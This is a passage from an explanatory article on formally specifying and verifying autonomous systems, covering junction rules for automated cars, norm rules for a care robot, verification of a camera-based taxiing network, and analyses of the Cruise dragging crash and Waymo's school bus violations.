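sg(E) = free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E)

With cs for "part of a junction", the condition for entering is:

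(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)

The formula describes, from back to front, the car on the approach road, some free road before the junction, and a large enough gap on the junction. If the car needs 6 m and a cyclist leaves only 3 m free, the formula is false.

The value of size(E) is still open. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code*, say it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. If it were only the length of the car, a 4.5 m space would count as safe for a 4.5 m car even with a lorry approaching fast.

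To predict conflicts, the logic also uses claims, the spaces that vehicles plan to drive through. There is a potential collision if the car's own claim overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation. Schwammberger and Alves compare a claim to a turn signal, so a driver who turns without signalling would give the software little warning.

The model represents pedestrians less well. It has no pavements, so a pedestrian is a dot on the road that is either present or absent. The model can't describe someone walking towards the kerb, and other software has to decide when the dot appears. This matters more with a newer wording of the junction rules, under which drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross as well as those already crossing. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) quote this wording in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in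 a Corroborative V&V Process*.

### Adding time and building the agent

Looking for a gap takes time, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second. Alves and Schwammberger therefore turned rules 170 and 171 into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. The automaton for rule 170 has four states and one clock:

1. The car is away from the junction.
2. It comes within a set distance of the junction and checks for potential collisions and pedestrians.
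3. If it finds none, it checks for a safe gap.
4. If there is a gap and the earlier conditions still hold, it enters the junction. Otherwise it returns to the second state.

The clock limits the checks to between t₁ and t₂ seconds, though neither time has a value yet. A car that never finds a gap alternates between the second and third states forever.

An earlier controller avoided endless waiting by raising a car's priority the longer it waited. For rule 172, on give-way signs, Schwammberger and Alves propose lowering the priority of the car at the sign and raising that of cars on the main road. They conclude that the main road will always have right of way, but this conflicts with preventing endless waiting. If a long wait can outweigh the penalty, the car eventually takes a priority that it does not have under the Highway Code; otherwise, it may be stuck for as long as the main road stays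 busy.

The automaton also provides the parts of an agent's plan. One plan that Alves and Schwammberger derive from rule 170 is:

~potential-collision : ~pedestrian-ahead <- checkForSafeGap

The sign ~ means "not". If there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead, the agent checks for a safe gap. AJPF could test whether an agent with such plans always stops at a stop sign and moves off only when there is a gap.

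As of 2022 this test was still a plan. Researchers had used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, for part of a proof that a controller based on the older version of the logic avoids collisions. Alves and Schwammberger intended to use UPPAAL to look for conflicts between rules too, such as a red light combined with a green arrow that permits a turn. They expected cars to resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules according to the situation.

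Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues point out that engineers usually prove one property at a time, because proving several together becomes very complex. They propose simulations to test whether a car that obeys each rule separately can obey them all at once. A car turning left, for example, has to signal in time, stay behind a cyclist and give way to a pedestrian.

### A care robot and a user who refuses help

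Robots that work in people's homes have no equivalent of the highway code. Sinem Getir Yaman, Radu Calinescu, Ana Cavalcanti and colleagues developed a language for writing such rules, based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. A rule has the form "when" something happens "then" the robot responds, often within a time limit. "Unless" clauses, called defeaters, cancel the response or replace it with another.

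Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the language with ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. With shortened names, its rule for falls is:

when UserFallen then CallHelp within 4 minutes
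unless (not assents) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes

The robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall. But if the user does not agree to this, the robot must not call during those four minutes. The second line is there to respect the user's autonomy. Another rule deals with fire:

when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes

Each rule seems sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot must not call until after 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03, so it can't obey both rules.

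A second analysis found a worse problem. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so "not assents" is true and the rule forbids the robot to call an ambulance for them. Calinescu and colleagues revised the rule to deal with both faults:

when UserFallen then CallHelp within 4 minutes
unless (not assents and responsive) then not CallHelp within 1 minute

The ban now applies only to people who respond, and it lasts one minute. This resolves the 12:01 conflict, but the user's refusal now prevents a call for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. After that minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The engineers could instead have kept the four-minute ban and lifted it whenever the smoke alarm sounded. That would also have resolved the conflict, while respecting her refusal for the full four minutes when there was no alarm.

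The revised rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If it sounds at 12:00, the robot has until 12:02 to call. If the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help before the robot has called, the new ban on calling lasts until 12:02:30, past the deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a safeguard in the running robot that lets the smoke alarm override the ban, but the written rules don't include it.

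### Four faults that software can find

Two kinds of tool look for such faults. One translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for interacting processes, and uses a model checker to compare them in pairs. The other, described by Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translates the whole set into logic. It then searches for a trace that obeys every rule and contains a particular event or behaviour. Depending on the question, the tool reveals a fault either by finding such a trace or by proving that none exists. The examples here concern a robot that helps people dress.

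| Fault | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No permitted trace triggers the rule | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and must not open them within 40 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule permits no new traces | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains, when other rules already ensure 20 |
| Over-restriction | No permitted trace contains a desired behaviour | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but should stay for 30 |
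| Insufficiency | Some permitted trace contains an undesired behaviour | The robot must open the curtains on request "unless the user is undressed", and opens them anyway |

The last example depends on how the language treats "unless". An "unless" clause with no response of its own only cancels the duty. The robot no longer has to open the curtains on an undressed user, but it still may. The rule forbids this only if the clause includes "then not OpenCurtain". *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents an editor for writing and debugging these rules, uses a similar curtain rule as its opening example.

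The first test finds only rules that can never apply without a violation. Feng and colleagues use another test for conflicts that depend on the situation, like the one between the fall and the smoke alarm. It searches for a moment when a rule starts to apply but other duties already block the response it requires. It doesn't detect every such conflict.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, some still on paper and one already deployed.

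| System | Rules | "Unless" clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Home assistance robot (ALMI) | 39 | 8 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 |
| Body sensors for patients | 29 | 4 |
| Monitoring of driver attention | 28 | 3 |
| Hospital triage | 26 | 20 |
| Checks of data-processing contracts | 26 | 4 |
| Industrial robot arm | 20 | 8 |
| Cars that give way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 |
| Tree-disease drone | 15 | 5 |
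| Total | 233 | 111 |

The rules contained 62 issues across all types of fault, about one for every four rules. The teams had met to review and agree the rules by hand, so people do overlook such problems. The dressing robot has more exceptions than rules, which suggests that it is hard to follow every interaction between them by reading.

For each fault, the software highlights the clauses responsible, so a lawyer or ethicist can see the cause without reading logic. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model that helps experts understand conflicts and redundancies, and demonstrates it on two conflicting ALMI rules.

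### Checking the robot against the rules

Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not follow them. To check this, engineers describe the robot's design in a diagram language called RoboChart, and a model checker compares the diagram with the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a team that had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency.

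The checker returned a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to get the user's agreement and call for help. This total of five minutes exceeds the four-minute limit, so the engineers have to change the design. Once a design passes, other tools can translate the diagram into code.

### Detecting a refusal

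In the rules, "assents" and "responsive" are yes-or-no values that the robot can look up. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using voice recognition to determine whether the user assents. To determine whether she is responsive, the robot would ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained neural network to check for a response. The robot may classify a deaf user who doesn't hear the question as unresponsive and call an ambulance she doesn't want. It may also treat a confused user who mumbles "no" after hitting her head as having refused.

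A clause such as "unless the user is distressed" would be harder still, because people show distress in different ways and some hide it. The engineers would have to choose signs of distress, such as crying or a raised voice, and the proof would be about those signs. Small error rates matter too. If a fall detector checks once a minute and wrongly reports a fall once in 1,000 checks, the robot will respond to more than one false alarm a day.

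Engineers also have to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again, since its sensor readings update many times a second while a person's consent may last for days or weeks. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the computing power needed to infer what a user wants.

### Who writes the rules

Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. The group begins with a principle such as autonomy, chooses an observable stand-in such as assent, and links that to a robot capability such as voice recognition. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) add an earlier step in which people state their values as goals and negotiate conflicts before anyone writes a rule. They tried this on a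 network of medical body sensors.

In practice, a smaller group has written the rules. For the nine case studies, it consisted of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, all co-authors of the paper. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose ALMI's tasks, but that is not the same as deciding how long a refusal should count. Users may also disagree, since one may want an ambulance after every fall while another dreads hospital. Calinescu and colleagues want future robots to adapt their rules to such differences without losing the formal guarantees, but regard this as an unsolved problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also addresses how to apply ethical rules while a machine is operating.

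Calinescu and colleagues say the developers should cancel the project if the group can't agree or the robot can't detect what the rules depend on. They consider cancelling a good result in these cases, though a company that has already paid for the robot may disagree.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) observes that what is obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write down as requirements. Even experts make mistakes. Feng and colleagues use the same formula, which describes a dressed user asking for the curtains to be opened, first as an example of a privacy concern and later as an example of desirable behaviour. The software processed the formula both times because its only information about which behaviour people want is what they enter.

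Consistency is a weak test of whether norms are right. A robot whose only rule is "when UserFallen then not CallHelp within 60 minutes" has no conflicting or redundant rules. The software would flag this rule only if someone had also specified that a person on the floor should be able to get help.

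## Verifying an aircraft that taxis by camera

The care robot needs a neural network to tell whether its user is responsive, and an automated car needs one to find pedestrians in camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer has adjusted to fit examples. To study how such a network affects a proof, several research groups have used an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway, which is a simpler task than a car's.

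Boeing's experimental system for this task uses a network called TaxiNet. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line from each camera image, and a controller steers to reduce both. Engineers call this a closed loop, because each estimate affects how the aircraft moves and therefore what the next image shows.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, state the main safety property, that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. With d for its distance from the centre line in metres, this is:

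G (|d| ≤ 8)

The formula refers to the aircraft's true position, not the network's estimate, so a wrong estimate does no harm if the aircraft recovers in time.

### Why no formula describes a runway

A specification for the network itself might begin "if the image shows the centre line two metres to the left, the estimate is two metres". The condition on the estimate is easy to write as a formula, but the condition on the image is not. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that engineers would have to define all the images that look like a runway. Even at 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Almost all of them are noise, and nobody has a rule for picking out the ones that look like a runway.

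"This is a pedestrian" is harder still to define. A pedestrian may be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or half hidden by a van, while a life-size photograph on a bus shelter is not a pedestrian. Developers can't write the definition, so they train a network on labelled examples, but the labels give the right answer only for the images in the collection. People may disagree about whether 20 m is the right safe distance, but "pedestrian" has no comparable threshold.

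Some networks do have a full specification, such as those in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which must agree with an existing policy at every point of a discretised input space. The paper also reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks applicants in a concept paper to verify learned components against a formal specification. Applicants with a camera network would first have to find such a specification.

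Researchers often verify local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly so, if no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. The property is precise, but Katz and colleagues note that it covers only noise and misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. It also applies to only one image at a time. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of disturbed images that would make a taxiing aircraft fail. They found such sequences, but considered formal verification with natural images intractable.

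### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues made a proof possible by replacing the camera with a generator, a second network that produces runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They trained it on 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

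They then connected the generator to the network that reads the images. The combined network takes four numbers and produces the estimates that determine the steering. This replaces the set of all images that look like a runway with the set of all images the generator can produce, which engineers can specify as a range for each of the four numbers.

The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, software calculated the sharpest left and right steering that any generated image could cause, then used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The runway in this study extends 10 m either side of the centre line. If its initial heading error is reasonably small, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position and reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft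 that start near the edge and point outwards, probably because they have no time to turn.

Boeing's TaxiNet has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The network in this proof is much smaller and reads 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. The generator has four hidden layers of 256 units and imitates a larger generator that was too complicated to verify. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes both reductions as simplifications to make verification tractable.

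The guarantee covers every sequence of images that the generator can produce, but no others. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could match each training image. This check is useful, but it can't show what happens in snow, because all those images show the same stretch of simulated runway. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced odd artefacts at the extremes. This was a sensible change, but people still decided which images counted as runways.

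### Why exact verification is hard

The networks in these proofs consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each unit has two modes, and once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, and the generator alone has 1,024 units.

Manas and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard. Units of this kind can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode any puzzle in propositional logic. A tool that verified every network quickly would also solve all those puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

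Practical tools save time by calculating bounds. Suppose part of a network computes x twice and subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that tracks only ranges calculates bounds of −1 and 1 for the result. These bounds are correct but too weak to prove that the result stays below 0.1. The tool can split the range of x into eleven equal parts and check each one, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.09. With four inputs, splitting every range this way gives 14,641 parts.

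Developers compare their tools in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, but the set covers only small changes to individual images.

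Closed loops are much harder to verify because errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
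|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 38% of the grey cells undecided. The failures presumably include starts where the car was too fast and too close for any controller to stop it. Computing the grey result would take one processor 43 days. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed most of the undecided colour cells. They estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

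For the colour images, they replaced the generator with one that has extra inputs representing physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can say which conditions the proof covers. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator's images to the camera's.

They also compared networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle. In about ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. The larger network was more accurate, however, with an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller one.

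Driving models are far larger than that attention network. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, an end-to-end model released in January 2026 that turns video into a planned path, has about 10 billion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many. Parameter count is only a rough guide to the difficulty of verification, but a closed-loop proof for a model this size seems a long way off.

### Replacing perception with a table of errors

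Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid the size problem by treating the camera and the network as a single black box and measuring how often it is wrong. They ran Boeing's full TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted its estimates into five bands of position and three of heading. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
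| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, does the same for position, and applies the controller's response. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The calculation would be no slower for a network with billions of parameters, because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible estimates.

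The researchers also added a guard that uses the network's internal values to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and the network got the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after several failures in a row. The guard reduced the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway.

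This result is a probability, and it depends on the table being right. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of what the aircraft will meet and that conditions don't change. The table can also miss rare errors. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero. But if the error occurred in one image in 1,000, a test of this size would miss it about 12% of the time. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but could do so for only four steps within two hours, and they left out transitions that never appeared in the data.

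### One wrong image or five in a row

Assuming that errors are independent can greatly change the result. Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of images, and the aircraft takes one image a second for 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A single error does little harm, because the next image corrects it. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after five errors in a row, during which it travels 25 m at 5 m/s. Still assuming independence, the chance that the network is wrong in any given five images is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

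Real errors tend to cluster because low sun or a worn line affects many images in a row. Suppose the network is still wrong in 1% of images overall, but after one wrong image the next is wrong 90% of the time.

| Over 100 images | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong image | 63% | 10% |
| At least five wrong in a row | 1 in 100 million | 7% |

Clustering makes an error-free run more likely, but it also makes the dangerous sequence about seven million times more likely. A test that measures only the overall error rate can't show whether errors cluster.

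In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright ones but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and straight.

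| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for every image | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of putting all the images into one table. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate tables fix this only for causes that engineers have anticipated. Within each kind of lighting, Watson and colleagues still treat errors as independent, so their model does not account for a skid mark that causes the network to make errors on ten images in a row.

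The aircraft may also enter an environment that none of the tables describe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a guarantee that weakens when the model is likely to be invalid in a new environment. This is less misleading than a fixed figure, but it requires data from the new environment.

### A small checker around a large planner

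Engineers who can't verify a driving network usually put a small verified checker around it, like Hasuo's supervisor for RSS or the Munich group's online verification. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate it.

The checker also needs less information than the planner. To keep a safe distance in a single lane, it needs to know the gap and the two speeds, but not whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a bus. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, point out that radar can measure the gap very reliably and that production cars already use it for adaptive cruise control. A checker for this task may therefore not need a neural network, which makes a strong case for using the method on motorways.

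The case is weaker where the checker needs information that radar can't supply, such as the colour of a traffic light or the position of a painted line. Suppose a verified checker takes over whenever TaxiNet places the aircraft in the outermost band of the taxiway. In tests by Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet recognised the outermost band on the right in 36% of the 629 images that showed the aircraft there, and placed the aircraft in the centre in 24%. On the left, it recognised the outermost band in 25% of the images that showed the aircraft there. The checker would therefore miss most of the images that should trigger it, even though its program is correct. The researchers think TaxiNet does best on the centre line because developers trained it mainly on aircraft following that line. TaxiNet had less training on aircraft that had strayed, which is when a checker matters most.

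A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. If two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. But if fog causes half of each sensor's misses and always blinds both, they fail together in at least 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often.

Another remedy is for the checker to allow for uncertain estimates. Groß and colleagues consider a network that estimates how much grip the vehicle ahead has. If the estimate is too uncertain, the checker replaces it with the worst case, and the car keeps a longer gap. In other versions, the checker adds a safety margin that depends on the uncertainty, or accepts more uncertainty when a crash would be less severe. This works for grip because a car can still drive using the worst-case value. For pedestrian detection, the worst case is that someone is ahead, so the car would have to brake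 whenever the network's output was too uncertain.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build the error rates into the checker. They calculate a range for each error rate from test data. As the aircraft moves, the checker tracks every probability distribution over its true position that is consistent with these ranges and the estimates so far. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under all of these distributions. For example, suppose an action must be at least 90% likely to be safe, and after a blurred image the chance that a right turn is safe lies between 85% and 95%. The checker blocks the turn because 85% is below the required 90%.

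In four simulated tasks, including TaxiNet, this method and its variants were safer than existing ones. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples some of the possible distributions, can handle larger models but lacks that guarantee. Even the slower version's guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the measured ranges. If fog raises the rates above those ranges, the checker may permit a turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

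## The Cruise dragging and the Waymo school bus violations

Regulators' filings and commissioned investigations describe failures at two American robotaxi companies in enough detail to compare the cars' behaviour with a formula. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. From 2025, cars from Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The formulas in this section were written after these events to state what the cars should have done, and do not describe either company's software.

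### The crash second by second

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in their reports. On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped onto it against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

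| Time (s) | Event | Cruise car's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 9 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her | 28 |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 30 |
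| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 31 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 30 |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.8 | The car stops, and 0.05 s later starts to pull over | 0 |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back | – |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes the software end the manoeuvre | – |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m | 0 |

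The car reached 12 km/h while it dragged her. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

According to Exponent, the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The arithmetic supports this. At 30 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in a little over 4 m, which leaves about 0.3 s for any delay before braking, but the software took half a second to command braking. Exponent thought a human driver could not have reacted in time either, though it accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

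### Two earlier warnings

California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and reduce speed. A simple formula for this is:

G (pedestrian on crosswalk ahead → slowing down)

The car had the information to apply this rule, since it was tracking the woman correctly and predicted that she would cross its lane. But its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of it when the car arrived. A runtime monitor with this formula would have raised an alarm more than seven seconds before the impact.

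Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the law. But the statute is looser than the formula because it also lets drivers take "any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian, so Cruise could argue that predicting her path was enough.

The second warning came almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. The Munich group's reachable sets might not have helped here, because they assume a limit on how fast pedestrians accelerate, and a person who has just been hit by a car exceeds that limit.

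### Why the car pulled over

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, so the roadside is normally a safer place to wait. The Cruise car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for cars that stopped in the road and blocked traffic, which Koopman suggests may have encouraged a design that moves away quickly.

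Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or touching it. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors identified in Exponent's report that led the car to drive on. The software failed to locate the woman, classified the crash as a side impact although the front bumper had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

The woman was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person. It ended the manoeuvre because of the slipping wheel, without recognising that someone was trapped. If it had not stopped then, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

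### Writing the missing rule

A specification that says "never hit anyone" is no help after the first impact, which has already violated it, whether the car then waits or drives on. The proof for pulling over in goal-aware RSS also assumes that the car starts with a safe gap. Passive safety is closer to what is needed, because it forbids a robot to move while it is touching anyone. Applied to this case, it becomes:

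G (person under car → standing still)

This rule would have changed nothing in San Francisco. The software had no belief that anyone was under the car, so a monitor that relied on the software's beliefs would have permitted the pull-over. A useful rule has to depend on something the car did know:

G (collision ∧ ¬cleared → (braking ∨ standing still))

"Collision" becomes true when the car detects that it has hit something, and stays true. "Cleared" becomes true when a person at the scene or watching remotely confirms that nobody is under the car or touching it. The Cruise car had detected a collision, though it misjudged what kind, so this rule would have kept it where it was. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

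The rule's effect now depends on how engineers define the predicate "collision". If they exempt side impacts, so that a car can clear the road after another driver scrapes its door, the rule would have failed in this case. If they exempt nothing, cars will sometimes block a lane after hitting a fallen branch. That seems acceptable if someone answers within seconds, but it may not be acceptable to a city with hundreds of robotaxis and a slow call centre.

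### A school bus rule with a wrong exception

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop for these signals and remain stopped. As a formula, this is:

G (school bus stopped ∧ signals active → ¬passing)

"Signals active" means the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out, and "passing" means driving into the stretch of road beside the bus. A complete version would need an exception for drivers on the other side of a divided highway, but the rule is still much easier to write than most of the German ones.

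Waymo's cars broke it anyway. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had features to keep a car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could conclude that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again while the signals were still active. In effect, the rule had become:

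G (school bus stopped ∧ signals active ∧ ¬impeding → ¬passing)

These features were older than the violations. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as impeding another vehicle when it was waiting for a school bus. The exception had been wrong all along, but its condition had not been met in these encounters before the release, so tests of the older software could have shown no violations.

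The rules "do not pass a school bus with active signals" and "move if you are impeding a priority vehicle" conflict whenever a car waiting for a school bus is in a priority vehicle's way. If engineers had written both rules as formulas, tools like those that check a care robot's rules could have found this conflict without any driving.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over remaining stationary for a school bus. In rulebook terms, Waymo reversed the order of two rules. The update also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which the filing does not describe.

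### Violations before and after the update

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, according to a district letter quoted in Government Technology, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The district told NHTSA of five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports totals of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. The Atlanta count starts in May 2025, so if any of those nine happened before the August release, the recalled defect cannot explain them.

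The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot penalise companies, opened its own investigation that month. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of one case, describes a different failure from the one in the recall. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus coming the other way. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

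This violation occurred because the remote agent wrongly judged that the bus's signals were inactive, not because of the rule or its exceptions. A monitor that accepted the agent's answer would have let the car proceed. One remedy would be to let a remote agent extend a stop but not end it while the car's own sensors still detect signals. The car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus because it had mistaken reflectors for flashing lights, and remote assistance presumably exists to resolve such cases.

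Perception may have contributed to other violations too. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data on the buses' "various light patterns and conditions". The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March 2026 in which another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

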